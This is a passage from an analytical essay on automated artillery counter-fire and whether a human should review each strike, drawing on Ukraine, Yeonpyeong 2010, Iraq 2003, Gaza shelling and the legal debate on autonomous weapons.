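The second row is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the other steps from three minutes. RUSI calls three minutes essentially the limit of what is physically possible, but the shell is in the air for less than half of that time. Software could shorten the rest, which is work on the ground, and a closer target would shorten the flight.

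Some published figures are lower. New Geopolitics' *The Artillery* (2025) puts Ukraine's cycle from sensor to strike at under three minutes and attributes this speed to live drone video, tablets and a digital fire control system called Kropyva. StrategyPage (2011), a military news site, claimed that guided shells could land within a minute of a detection by ARTHUR, a radar South Korea was introducing. At 25 kilometres, the shell's flight alone takes longer than that. The site also said ARTHUR could locate a gun to within two metres, while the U.S. Army expects about 30 metres from its Q-53 radar, so the site's figures deserve little weight.

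Ordinary counter-fire has been much slower than the fastest examples. Watling and Reynolds, two RUSI analysts, found that Russian counter-fire usually took about 30 minutes unless drones helped, according to a summary of their research on the defence news site 19FortyFive. A two-minute review would make a 30-minute response about 7% longer. An army that slow has far more to gain from finding the causes of its existing delay than from skipping the review.

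### How long the weapon stays

In the summer of 2026, journalists from the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner (2026) watched a crew fire a Grad, a Soviet-designed truck that carries 40 rockets. It can launch all 40 in 20 seconds, and Ukrainian crews leave the firing position within a minute. A crew that fires all 40 in one salvo could therefore be gone 80 seconds after its first rocket, well before return fire lands, even if that takes only three minutes.

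The crew that the journalists watched stayed longer. It fired five rockets, waited to learn where they had landed, adjusted its aim and fired 15 more. Each rocket took two minutes to reach the target, so the crew must have stayed at the launch point for more than three minutes after firing its first rocket, even if it received the correction immediately and packed up within a minute. A short review might let a crew like this escape.

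Many guns stay where they are after firing. Trench Art's *Dug In and Camouflaged, Russian Artillery Is 'Quite Hard to Destroy'* reports that by 2025 drones had made it so dangerous to drive a gun in the open that crews on both sides hid their guns and left them in place. The analyst Andrew Perpetua, who had watched large numbers of drone videos, said that firing and then driving away was "100-percent guaranteed to cause more deaths to artillery crew". That is too strong, since the Grad crews still do it, but a howitzer hidden under a camouflage net will still be there five minutes after it fires, and probably the next day.

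Leaving the launch point no longer keeps a crew safe, either, because a drone can find the truck on the road. The day after the journalists' visit, a Russian Lancet, a drone that flies into its target and explodes, hit the same Grad as the truck returned from a firing position. A shell aimed at the launch point would have missed it. The strike damaged the vehicle and wounded two of the crew, but the Grad has since returned to service.

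### Three minutes or five

Suppose return fire lands three minutes after detection without a review and five minutes after with one. As with the one-minute review in the earlier example, the delay loses only the launchers that leave in between:

launchers lost to review = number of launchers × (share gone by minute 5 − share gone by minute 3)

The table applies this to 100 launchers of three kinds, using departure times invented for illustration and the generous assumption that return fire hits every launcher still there.

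| Kind of launcher | Gone by minute 3 | Leave between 3 and 5 | Still there at 5 | Hit without review | Hit with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket trucks that fire one salvo | 90 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Crews that wait to correct their aim | 10 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Dug-in guns | 5 | 5 | 90 | 95 | 90 |

Review cuts hits on rocket trucks from ten launchers in a hundred to five. Against crews that wait for corrections, it means 60 fewer hits in a hundred. Anyone who argues for automation because of its speed therefore has to show that enemy crews tend to leave during the two minutes that review takes, not merely that they leave quickly.

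The enemy can also adapt. Crews soon learn how long return fire takes and try to leave just before it arrives. If the reply takes five minutes instead of three, they stay for four and a half minutes instead of two and a half. The reply hits few of them either way, but each crew fires for two minutes longer. A fast reply can therefore be valuable even when it hits nothing, because it limits how long crews dare to keep firing.

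### Two more minutes under fire

How much more the enemy can fire during a review depends on the weapon. RUSI quotes a Soviet planning table under which 12 howitzers fire 600 rounds in 15 minutes at infantry spread over 33 hectares. At an even rate, a two-minute delay would allow another 80 rounds. The real figure could be higher, because Soviet and Russian gunners try to fire most of their rounds in the first five or six minutes. A Grad launcher that fires its whole load in 20 seconds is already empty when a reply lands three minutes later, so delaying the reply allows no extra rounds.

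The later rounds are usually less deadly than the first, because the first 45 to 60 seconds of shelling generally drive infantry into cover. Soldiers near a bunker are inside it during minutes three to five. A patrol in an open field may have no cover, and then the later rounds are as dangerous as the first.

Also, a delay causes these deaths only if a faster reply would have stopped the fire. If a battery fires back and hits one of 12 howitzers, the other 11 keep firing.

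### When the review is part of finding the target

In Ukraine the check often makes a hit possible, although the three-to-five-minute example treats it only as a delay. The commander of a Ukrainian drone unit, whom Forbes called "Michael", said that radar may narrow a gun's position only to an area of 200 by 200 metres, which is too large for a direct strike. Isegoria's *Pinpointing the exact firing location is a job for the drones* quotes him as saying that drones then find the exact position and show whether the gun is still there. Charter97's report of the same interview adds his advice to strike immediately after confirming the coordinates.

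This is one officer's account of his own work, but an artilleryman describes something similar. Captain Ivan Harapko of Ukraine's 45th Artillery Brigade said in January 2026 that his side locates and strikes enemy guns "when aerial reconnaissance is possible", and that it had done so several times in the past month (ArmyInform, *Counter-battery warfare and strikes on enemy drone operators*, 2026).

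If a drone has to look at the target anyway, an officer can watch the same video and decide whether to refuse the strike, which adds a few seconds. Requiring a review is a greater handicap when no drone can fly, such as on a foggy night, because the officer must then either fire at a coordinate without video or not fire. A Grad commander told Frontliner that bad weather grounds drones and jamming can stop them, while rockets work around the clock.

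### Yeonpyeong, 2010

On 23 November 2010 North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island with a marine garrison and a village, killing two marines and two civilians. The attack is one of the best arguments for a fast reply, because there was little doubt about who was firing and the response came too late to stop the first barrage.

Jung (2010), in *Military under fire for passive responses*, reports that North Korea fired about 150 shells between 2.34 and 2.46 p.m. and another 20 between 3.12 and 3.29. South Korea's howitzers began to return fire 13 minutes after the first shell, a minute after the first barrage ended. They fired 80 shells, which hit barracks and other facilities because the crews could not target the North Korean guns directly. The island's weapon-locating radar was reportedly not working properly. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2010) says the North had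 used rocket launchers and had moved them before the return fire arrived.

The barrage averaged 12 or 13 shells a minute. If return fire had silenced the guns, a reply after five minutes would have spared the island roughly 88 shells, and a reply after three minutes roughly 112. On those assumptions, a two-minute review would have let about 25 more shells land, while the actual delay let the whole barrage land.

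A slow review does not seem to have caused that delay. An official at the Joint Chiefs of Staff, South Korea's top military headquarters, said the marines first took shelter and then regrouped, and some howitzers were elsewhere for exercises. He also said the commander on the spot had to choose the level of response without knowing at first how many shells had landed. Automatic fire would have removed that last difficulty, but the howitzers that were out of position still could not have fired, and without a working radar there would have been no launch point to aim at.

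The marines' return fire also did not prevent the second attack, which began 25 minutes later. Some legislators asked why fighter jets had not then bombed the North's guns. The defence minister, Kim Tae-young, said he had feared a full-scale war. The United Nations Command later found that the return fire was justified self-defence and complied with the armistice, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

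### "Act first, report later"

South Korea responded by leaving the decision to return fire to front-line commanders. On 7 December 2010 a new defence minister, Kim Kwan-jin, told them to act first and report afterwards, and said that self-defence included striking the place in North Korea from which an attack came. In March 2012 he told marines on Yeonpyeong to reply with up to ten times the enemy's fire. Yang describes both orders in *Will Every Issue Become a Dispute Over 'North Korea-Originated Response'?*.

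The rule outlasted him, and in February 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol gave a marine unit the same instruction, according to Free Malaysia Today's *S. Korea’s Yoon tells Marines to ‘act first, report later’ if provoked* (2024). More recent public orders have called for speed without repeating the phrase. In January 2026 General Jin Yong-sung, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told units including the Yeonpyeong marines to respond promptly and "in line with established principles and standards", according to Yim (2026), in *Top general calls for readiness in event of enemy provocations*.

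In September 2026 another new defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, said that a firm response to provocation was "the minister's order". Oh's *A Firm Response to Enemy Provocation Is the Minister's Order* (2026), from the Korean news agency Newspim, interprets this as support for commanders on the spot. The Korea Times' *S. Korea vows stern response after N. Korea threatens new border measures* (2026) reports that on 20 October Jin ordered front-line troops to respond decisively if North Korea used the South's legitimate operations as a pretext for further provocations. Local commanders therefore probably still have the authority to return fire without asking first, though none of these statements gives the full current rule.

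That arrangement is compatible with a commander's review because it delegates the decision to a person who can refuse to fire. It avoids the delay of a call to headquarters, and a person still judges each strike. South Korea's experience is therefore a good argument for letting a major decide instead of a general, but a much weaker one for letting software decide.

There is also an argument from deterrence. CSIS's *South Korea's Offensive Military Strategy and Its Dilemma* describes a policy of promising to retaliate automatically and without hesitation, so that North Korea expects a response to any attack. "Automatically" here means with political resolve, and the policy does not require a machine to fire. Such a promise may well prevent attacks, but if one comes anyway, or seems to, the promise leaves officers less room to ask whether they have understood what happened.

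On 30 July 2026 troops near the border city of Paju mistook an American marine drone for a North Korean threat and issued an alert, according to Oh's *Respond Firmly and Without Hesitation if the Enemy Provokes* (2026). People made that mistake, so a commander's review could also be wrong.

### What air defence shows about people who supervise machines

Automation bias does more than lead an officer to approve a bad target that the software has proposed. The officer may also fail to notice a danger, such as a house beside the mortar, because the software has not flagged it. A simple model shows what this does to a review:

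errors caught = errors proposed × share of proposals checked × chance that a check reveals the error

Suppose the software proposes 100 strikes and ten of them are wrong. An officer who checks every one against a drone's video, and recognises nine errors in ten, stops nine bad strikes. After weeks of correct proposals, the same officer may properly check only one in three, and then stops three. An officer who sees only the radar's coordinate can recognise almost none of the errors, however conscientious they are, so the review still takes two minutes but stops almost no bad strikes.

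Air defence crews have been in this position for decades. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems. They also examined four cases of failure in detail: the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, and the shooting down of friendly aircraft by the American Patriot system.

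Bode and Watts found that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with a "minimal but impossibly complex" role. An operator who has watched a screen for hours suddenly has to judge within seconds whether the machine is right. Better training helps, but Bode and Watts say it does not fully solve the problem.

Bode and Watts's study is good evidence that a person can be present, with formal authority, and still exercise almost no control. It cannot show how often this happens, because they chose cases in which an aircraft had come down. When an operator identifies a track as an airliner and holds fire, there is no crash and usually no inquiry.

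Some of this carries over to counter-fire. Both jobs involve a symbol on a screen, a short deadline and fear of being hit. The deadline is less absolute in counter-fire, because firing back cannot stop the round already in the air. But an officer with a doubtful aircraft track can check it against airliners' published routes and broadcast identities, while a counter-fire officer has no similar signal showing who is inside a house.

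### What battlefield mistakes show about human judgement

CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the U.S. Navy, provides evidence against relying on a last human decision. It found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. Friendly fire accounted for 17% of American casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003.

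CNA concludes that a person at the trigger will not eliminate the risk to civilians, and it recommends doing part of the work of protecting them earlier. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan did this from 2009, for example by studying normal civilian life in an area before an operation. CNA's analysis suggests that civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions.

These figures do not measure how good human judgement is. If half the casualties came from misidentification, we still don't know how many decisions people made, how many were wrong, or how many strikes they rightly called off. To compare human judgement with automatic fire, we would need all three numbers and the machine's error rate under the same conditions.

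The mistakes also differ in kind. The sniper saw a person and misjudged what he was doing, whereas in counter-fire based on radar alone, nobody has seen the yard. Removing the officer would eliminate the risk of misreading a picture of the yard, but it would also leave nobody who could ask for one.

A single error in air defence can kill everyone on a full airliner, even if civilians are rare in the sky over a battle. Three of the four cases that Bode and Watts studied involved airliners. CNA, however, lists air defence among the settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify, which would make it a suitable place to start with autonomous weapons.

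### Iraq, 2003: a review that did not look

During the invasion of Iraq, American and British ground forces reviewed their artillery strikes quite differently, and neither system prevented heavy civilian casualties. *Coalition Conduct in the Ground War*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's report *Off Target*, describes both systems.

The U.S. Army's Third Infantry Division programmed its batteries with a list of 12,700 sites, including schools, mosques and hospitals, that they could not fire on without a manual override. Officers of its Second Brigade tried to keep strikes at least 500 metres from such places, though they sometimes accepted 300. The division also sent 16 lawyers into the field. The senior one, Colonel Cayce, reviewed 512 missions, and lawyers with the brigades approved others, many of them counter-fire. Cayce said his commander never overruled his advice not to attack and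 sometimes refused targets that Cayce had called lawful.

So the reviewers had real authority, but for counter-fire they lacked information. The brigade generally required someone to see a target before firing, but for return fire it accepted a radar detection alone. The lawyers then had to judge the danger to civilians from pre-war population figures, without knowing whether anyone was there at the time. Cayce tried to confine cluster strikes on populated areas to the night, when he "was hoping kids were hunkered down."

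The weapon made the lack of information more dangerous. The Americans normally answered mortar fire with six ordinary high-explosive shells. At longer range, the division used a rocket launcher called MLRS, whose rockets scatter small bomblets. A standard volley of six rockets released 3,864 bomblets over a circle one kilometre in radius. If the brigade measured its 500-metre gap from the aim point, bomblets could still land on the hospital the gap was meant to protect. About 16% of the bomblets failed to explode on impact, which would leave some 600 on the ground after each volley.

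Officers complained that MLRS with bomblets was their only long-range rocket, so they often used it for counter-fire when a single warhead would have been enough. If only one weapon is available, a reviewer can approve or refuse its use but can't choose a safer one.

British forces had no lawyers in the field, but they required an observer or a drone to confirm that no civilians were present, even for counter-fire. "At no time did we fire where we couldn't see," said Colonel Baldwin, a British officer. Even so, British cluster shells caused dozens of civilian casualties in and around Basra. At 4.45 a.m. on 30 March 2003, a strike on tanks hidden in a date grove among houses injured nine members of one family. At night, most of the people at risk are indoors, where an observer or a drone cannot see them.

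American cluster attacks killed and injured more civilians. In Nadir, a poor neighbourhood of al-Hilla, local elders counted 38 dead and 156 injured from an attack on 31 March. The town's hospital treated 109 injured civilians from the neighbourhood that day, 30 of them children. Human Rights Watch (2003) estimated that cluster munitions killed or injured more than 1,000 civilians in the war, including casualties from bomblets dropped by aircraft.

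The chapter establishes that the American process required less evidence for counter-fire than for other strikes because of how the target had been found, regardless of who lived near it. Human Rights Watch does not establish which of these strikes answered incoming fire, so it would be wrong to blame all this on counter-fire. The two armies' records also don't show that observers work better than lawyers, because the armies fought in different places with different weapons, and the Americans fired far more.

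Speed does not fully explain the lower standard. Planners of the American air campaign still estimated the likely harm to civilians when targets appeared at short notice. According to ICRC's *II. Conduct of the air war*, an official told Human Rights Watch that they did this "very quickly" because software could rapidly model a bomb's effects. Such an estimate still depends on knowing who is in the target area.

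### What a useful review needs

A review has to give the officer enough time to find something out. Two minutes is enough if a drone is already over the launch point, but not if the nearest one is five minutes away. A fixed time allowance for "human approval" therefore makes a review possible only if the information can arrive before the time runs out.

The information also has to be independent of the radar. Bode and Watts say that an operator needs to understand how the system works, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around the target, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. In counter-fire, understanding the system would include knowing that the radar becomes less reliable when several weapons fire together. Understanding the situation requires a camera, an observer or a recent report from people nearby. Looking at the same coordinate again does not verify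 it, and a map helps only if it has been kept correct. At Qana, several officers reviewed the strike using a map with a pin in the wrong place.

A reviewer with a "reject" button has real authority to refuse a strike only if superiors will accept the refusal. Cayce had that authority because his commander listened to him. A South Korean officer may have the authority on paper to hold fire while finding out whether a shot was accidental, but the minister has ordered a firm response. After North Korea fired on a guard post in 2020, a former deputy chief of the Joint Chiefs criticised the military for judging too early that the shots were accidental. An officer who expects trouble for refusing a strike, but none for approving a wrong one, will approve most of the strikes shown on the screen.

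The software also has to hold fire when nobody answers, because otherwise it could fire without review whenever a radio fails or an officer is busy. The soldiers under mortar fire remain in danger during that wait. An army can shorten the wait by adding reviewers and keeping a drone overhead, and can make it safer by building shelters.

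## Whether rules set in advance can replace review of each strike

Soldiers under fire stay exposed while an officer reviews each strike, so a commander may want to decide once, before the first round arrives. For example, the commander could give an order at dawn, valid until dusk, for the guns to fire at any place within ten kilometres from which the enemy shells the base. If a mortar fires from a yard at noon, the software passes the coordinates to the guns and they fire. The commander has chosen the area, the hours, the weapon and the kind of target, but nobody has considered whether to strike this particular yard.

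An order like this gives standing permission to fire. Armies also issue standing prohibitions, such as the American division's no-fire list in Iraq. Soldiers can follow a prohibition without knowing what is happening at the site, because a hospital on the list is off limits whoever is inside. The dispute is about whether standing permission can replace a person's judgement on each strike.

### The Israeli lawyers in Gaza

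Speaking about the Israeli army's shelling of Gaza, Lieutenant Colonel Noam Neuman told Human Rights Watch in June 2006, "We review the policy and not each strike." He said the army's lawyers could not go to the field in every case, but they regularly checked the policy and the intelligence and discussed them with the commander.

Neuman was describing legal review. People fired these guns, and an artillery officer may have judged each strike. This is still an example of an army whose lawyers worked on the general rule and left the individual launch point to someone else.

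His claim that the lawyers could not review strikes individually is doubtful. In April 2006, after a sharp increase in shelling, the army fired about 150 shells a day. If a typical mission used ten shells, there were 15 missions a day, which a few lawyers working in shifts could have reviewed. Human Rights Watch points out that American lawyers had reviewed individual strikes during the invasion of Iraq. It adds that a surveillance balloon regularly flew over northern Gaza, so the army probably had live pictures of at least some of the ground.

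Reviewing a policy also works only if the reviewers learn its effects. Colonel Liron Liebman, the chief military prosecutor, said the army did not investigate every injury to a bystander, and opened criminal investigations into its fire only for gross negligence. The army often did not know that its shells had hit homes, so its lawyers judged the policy without a full record of the harm. Human Rights Watch argues that prompt investigations could have averted the deaths at Beit Hanoun. That is hard to prove, since a technical fault may have caused them, but the army would at least have learned that its shells were landing on houses.

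The army also relied on advance warnings, telling residents through leaflets, Palestinian officials and the media to keep away from launch areas. "Warning civilians is what allows us to do this," Neuman said. But a general warning does not show that anyone has left, and civilians who stay keep their legal protection. Human Rights Watch notes that if warnings removed this protection, Palestinian groups could warn the people of Sderot, an Israeli town near Gaza, and then fire at it without regard for those who remained.

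### What an officer can settle beforehand

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks. The paper covers autonomous weapons in general, but this division shows which parts of a counter-fire decision an officer can make in advance.

| Task | The question in counter-fire | Can an officer settle it at dawn? |
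|---|---|---|
| Classify the target in law | Is an enemy mortar a military objective? | Yes |
| Gather information | What is at the launch point? | Partly: a map shows the houses, but not who will be in them at noon |
| Judge how reliable the information is | Is the radar track good enough to act on? | Partly: the order can set a standard, such as two tracked rounds |
| Identify the individual target | Is the mortar where the shells will land? | No |

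Sari gives a similar example for the last task. Even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, an officer may not know whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. The duty concerns the actual object, so he concludes that nobody can fully meet that duty when they switch the system on.

In the ICRC's view, the user has to assess every possible strike before activation, so an officer may switch the system on only where every reasonably foreseeable strike would be lawful. On Sari's account, by contrast, the machine carries out part of the verification itself, so the army needs a machine that can do it. A gun that fires on a radar track meets neither requirement in a town, because the officer cannot foresee who will be in each yard and the radar cannot show who is there.

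For some weapons, rules set in advance come closer to replacing review of each strike. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles over a chosen area and searches for radar signals. If a signal matches one in its library of hostile radars, the Harpy dives onto the source, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. Sari thinks this delegates little to the machine, because the hostile signal is the feature that defines the target.

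Firing reveals a mortar's position, much as transmitting reveals a radar's. But an ordinary artillery shell cannot detect the mortar or turn back, so it lands on the coordinate even if the crew left while it was in the air. The nearest equivalent to the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, would be an armed drone that flies to the launch point, searches for a mortar and breaks off if it finds none. Strikes under a standing permission would then be much less likely to hit an empty yard. The drone would need software that recognises a mortar by its appearance, however, which is less certain than matching a radar signal, and finding the mortar would not show whether a family is living beside it.

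### The case for deciding in advance

Officers have more time to study maps, consult a lawyer and ask which fields farmers use when they write orders in advance than when their base is being shelled. CNA recommended doing part of the work of protecting civilians earlier for a similar reason. The argument is that if people control the whole process well, one more human decision at the end may add little.

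The law gives some support to the case for reviewing each strike. Most states now reject the view that the duty to take precautions applies only to the higher levels of command. Switzerland and Austria argued when states were drafting Additional Protocol I in the 1970s that the duty could realistically apply only at those levels, in which case careful review of a policy might have been enough. Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. The British military manual, which Sari cites, extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers, provided they have some discretion in how they carry out the attack.

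The law does not require certainty. Its drafters considered requiring attackers to "ensure" that every target was a military objective, but rejected this as unrealistic. Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France's standard is "reasonable certainty". An order issued in advance could include such a threshold.

In the invented departure times used earlier, 90% of the crews that wait to correct their aim are still in place after three minutes, but only 10% of the rocket trucks are. A rule that the launcher must more likely than not still be there would therefore allow a counter-attack after three minutes against the waiting crews but not the trucks. The rule would depend on the radar distinguishing the two, which the Q-53 often failed to do in testing.

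Another advantage of a rule is that fatigue does not affect it. Suppose the enemy fires from 100 places in a week. At 20 of them, homes are so close that return fire would kill residents. At four others, farmers are working in the open.

| Arrangement | Strikes on civilians that go ahead |
|---|---|
| A tired officer who catches three bad strikes in ten | About 17 of 24 |
| A standing refusal to fire near homes, with no officer | 4 of 24 |
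| Both | About 3 of 24 |

The rule does far better than the tired officer, although crews near homes go on firing unless the army can stop them in some other way. It saves lives here by refusing strikes near homes in advance. Its standing permission for other strikes still allows the remaining four, which hit people whom no map shows. The example is a good argument for adding rules to a commander's review, but it gives little reason to drop the review.

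A machine might also apply a threshold more consistently than a frightened officer, but nobody has published the error rates that would show whether it does so in counter-fire.

### What states learned from mines

States have used mines for more than a century. Laying one is a kind of standing permission, because whoever lays it decides in advance that it will blow up whatever sets it off. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari does not, because a mine only reacts and does not select between targets, but both would agree that the person who lays a mine does not know who will set it off.

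Governments first tried to make mines safer by restricting how they were built and used. A 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once the user lost control of them. A 1996 agreement on landmines called for fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine could stay active. In 1997 most states decided that such restrictions were not enough for mines that a person can set off and banned them, though not mines designed to be set off by vehicles.

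Automatic counter-fire is safer than a mine in one respect. A child who wanders into a minefield can set off a mine, but normally only a projectile in flight can trigger return fire. Counter-fire is worse in another respect, because a mine explodes beside whoever set it off, while return fire lands at the launch point, where residents may remain after the crew has left.

### What changes between dawn and noon

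The ICRC says that instructions issued before an attack are not enough on their own, because the attacker has a continuing duty to cancel or suspend a strike that turns out to be unlawful. That duty would have no purpose if the earlier decision were final.

Some military manuals require further checks even for ordinary target lists. According to Sari, the Danish and Norwegian manuals say that putting a person or object on an approved list does not complete the check, and the British manual requires constant review of such lists. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit using it moves elsewhere. These lists at least name a particular building that someone has studied, whereas the order at dawn to return fire automatically names none.

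International judges have also looked at individual targets. In 2005 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav army general, over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The judges rejected the defence that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence that supported attacking the specific target and found none. In 2009 the appeal judges in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, refused to treat attacks as lawful just because of the kind of zone where they took place. They required a case-by-case distinction between civilians and combatants. An officer who marks a whole district as a call-for-fire zone could not rely on the zone alone to justify a strike.

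Israel's Supreme Court took a similar approach in a case on targeted killings in December 2006, six months after Neuman's remark. It required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about a civilian the army accused of taking part in the fighting. The ruling concerned attacks on people, so it does not directly cover shelling a field, but an army cannot collect such information about a person it has not yet identified.

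Planners often estimate the likely harm of a strike beforehand, which is lawful for a fixed target that somebody has studied, and a defender of standing permissions can cite this practice. But Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar whom Sari quotes, thinks assessing proportionality at the planning stage is adequate only for deliberate missions by weapons that do not loiter in search of a target. Automatic counter-fire is not a deliberate mission, because nobody knows the target until the enemy fires.

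### The enemy picks the place

If a battery has standing permission to return fire automatically, the enemy mortar crew decides where its shells will land. A crew that wants the battery to shell a clinic can set up beside it, fire a few rounds and leave. The ICRC warns that an enemy may deceive an autonomous weapon by hacking it or feeding it false signals. The mortar crew needs no such technical skill, because firing a real round from the chosen place is enough.

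The crew can trick an officer in the same way, since the officers at Qana also approved fire beside a UN compound. But an officer can notice that the launch point is odd or ask what the enemy would gain from return fire. That question would have been worth asking in the case of the Syrian colonel stranded in Harim.

An enemy can also learn a rule more easily when a machine applies it the same way every time. A crew could fire single rounds from 600, 500 and 400 metres outside a village and see which of them drew return fire. Mandelblit kept Israel's safety distance secret to prevent this. The enemy can exploit a standing refusal by firing from places where the artillery will not reply. A standing permission gives it some control over where the battery fires, and the people living at the launch point are harmed.

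### Who is responsible when nobody chose the yard

If automatic return fire kills a family, several people had a part in it. A commander signed the order, an officer switched the system on, an operator had a few seconds to cancel the strike, and engineers wrote the software. The ICRC insists that humans remain accountable for the attack, but does not address how hard it may be to hold them to account in practice.

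The British manual's test is one way to find the right person, because it is based on who had discretion. In a fully automatic system, that is mainly the commander who chose the area and the hours. The operator had discretion only if they had the time and information to make a decision.

The reasonable-commander standard makes it harder to prove the commander at fault, because the commander decided at dawn, with no information about this yard at noon. The operator had a coordinate and four seconds, and the radar was working within its limits. Everyone involved can say they acted reasonably, and nobody is held responsible for the deaths. Automation did not create this problem, since people fired the guns at Beit Hanoun and the army prosecuted nobody there either. But a standing permission separates the person's decision from the strike by design.

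The best answer is to judge the order itself. A court can ask whether it was reasonable for a commander to allow shelling anywhere in a town for twelve hours, knowing that people lived there. The ICRC takes this view when it says that activating an autonomous weapon without knowing what else could set it off is an indiscriminate attack. In counter-fire, the commander would have to know how often the radar reports false targets.

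This works only if the army records who signed the order, what they knew and where each shell landed. Under a policy like the one Liebman described, many of the strikes that could show an order was reckless would not be investigated. A commander's review makes responsibility easier to trace, because one identifiable person had the job of looking at the yard.

### An empty desert and a town

The number of strikes matters as well as the risk of each one. Suppose p is the chance that civilians are close to any one launch point, and the guns fire at n launch points before someone switches the system off. If the launch points are independent of each other, then:

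chance that at least one strike lands among civilians = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Place | Chance for one strike (p) | After 5 strikes | After 50 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Town | 30% | 83% | Almost certain |

The values of p are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar pair of values. A limit of five strikes cuts an already small risk to a tenth in the desert, but in the town at least one strike is still likely to land among civilians.

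The arguments on both sides also come out differently in the two places.

| Argument | Empty desert | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians may be absent | Often true, if somebody has checked | False |
| A machine may make fewer errors | Most errors waste a shell | An error of 50 metres can hit the wrong house |
| Control over the whole process is enough | The commander can foresee nearly every possible strike | The commander cannot foresee who will be at each launch point |
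| Facts change after the order | Mostly the position of friendly patrols and travellers | People move in and out of the danger area every minute |
| The enemy chooses the target | It chooses between patches of sand | It chooses which street the guns will shell |
| Nobody is clearly responsible | The commander could foresee the likely results | The commander could foresee that civilians would die, but not which strike would kill them |

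The case for a standing permission is therefore strong in the desert and very weak in the town. Even in the desert, somebody has to confirm that the area is empty and keep checking. For example, boys were playing football on land around Beit Lahiya in Gaza that counted as open ground.

A careful order for the desert might allow automatic return fire in one box on the map for six hours, after a drone has searched it that morning. The system would fire only at a point from which the radar had tracked two rounds in the last minute, and would stop after five strikes. An officer would watch throughout and could switch it off. Requiring two rounds would screen out most isolated false targets and give better evidence that the mortar is still there.

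Along a border, the risk of escalation is a reason for a person to decide on each strike, even in an empty desert with no civilians nearby. The ICRC lists escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 regulates US autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version, cited by Sari (2026), counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from the person operating it. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

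When automatic counter-fire reacts to a shell, the more natural reading is that the system selects the target. The officer who typed in the order did not know then which mortars would fire, or whether any would. An army might argue that the officer had already selected a target group, "any mortar that shells this base", and that the counter-fire is therefore semi-autonomous, but this stretches the meaning of a "specific" target group.

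Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before it goes into service. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles, but it describes their task as intercepting attacks. That fits C-RAM, but a gun that shells the launch point does not intercept anything, so the exemption does not seem to cover it. Such a gun would need the senior review, but the directive would not forbid it outright.

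The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgement", the phrase Sharkey cited against a mere veto, but it does not clearly require a person to judge each strike. A commander who set the rules at dawn could claim to have exercised appropriate judgement then, and the directive does not settle whether that was enough.

### The draft international definition

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019, their expert group agreed that human judgement is "essential" to ensure that any use of these weapons complies with the law. According to the ICRC, many states have since called for context-specific human judgement. Neither phrase makes clear whether the context can be a whole district over a day or must be a single location at a particular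 moment.

A draft text that the group's chair circulated on 5 June 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The draft excludes systems for which the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined "the specific target or group of targets". This exclusion leaves the same loophole as the American directive, because a state could describe every mortar within range as one group and claim that the rules do not apply to its counter-fire.

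Sari reads the exclusion more narrowly, as applying only when people have determined the concrete object of attack and not just its category. On that reading, automatic counter-fire falls outside the exclusion and is covered. The drafters could remove the doubt by saying that a "group" means particular objects that someone has already found.

Delegations also disagree about how many tasks a machine has to perform before the rules apply. Some want a narrow definition, so that new rules do not cover weapons that armies already use lawfully. Others worry that a narrow definition would leave a loophole. If the rules covered only machines that identify, select and engage targets, an army could avoid them by having a person approve every target without looking at it. Counter-fire approved this way would be outside the definition, though people near the launch point would be in just as much danger.

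### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC has called for a new treaty since 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly. For all others it proposes limits:

- only targets that are military objectives by nature;
- a limited area, a limited time and a limited number of strikes;
- no use where civilians or civilian objects are present;
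- effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time, as far as this is feasible.

These limits would rule out automatic counter-fire in a town, however accurate the radar. The careful order for the desert might satisfy them, though it is unclear whether it would meet the ban on targeting people. Return fire at a mortar is aimed at an object, even if it kills the crew, just as an anti-vehicle mine may kill a driver. But an army that fires at launch points mainly to hit the crews would struggle to claim that its system targets only equipment.

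The ICRC says its proposals are based on existing law and current practice, but it admits that states disagree about which limits the law already imposes, which is one reason it wants a treaty. The proposals are stricter than current law in at least one respect. They would never allow an autonomous system to attack a mortar when civilians are nearby, which a commander may sometimes lawfully do today.

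### Geneva, November 2026

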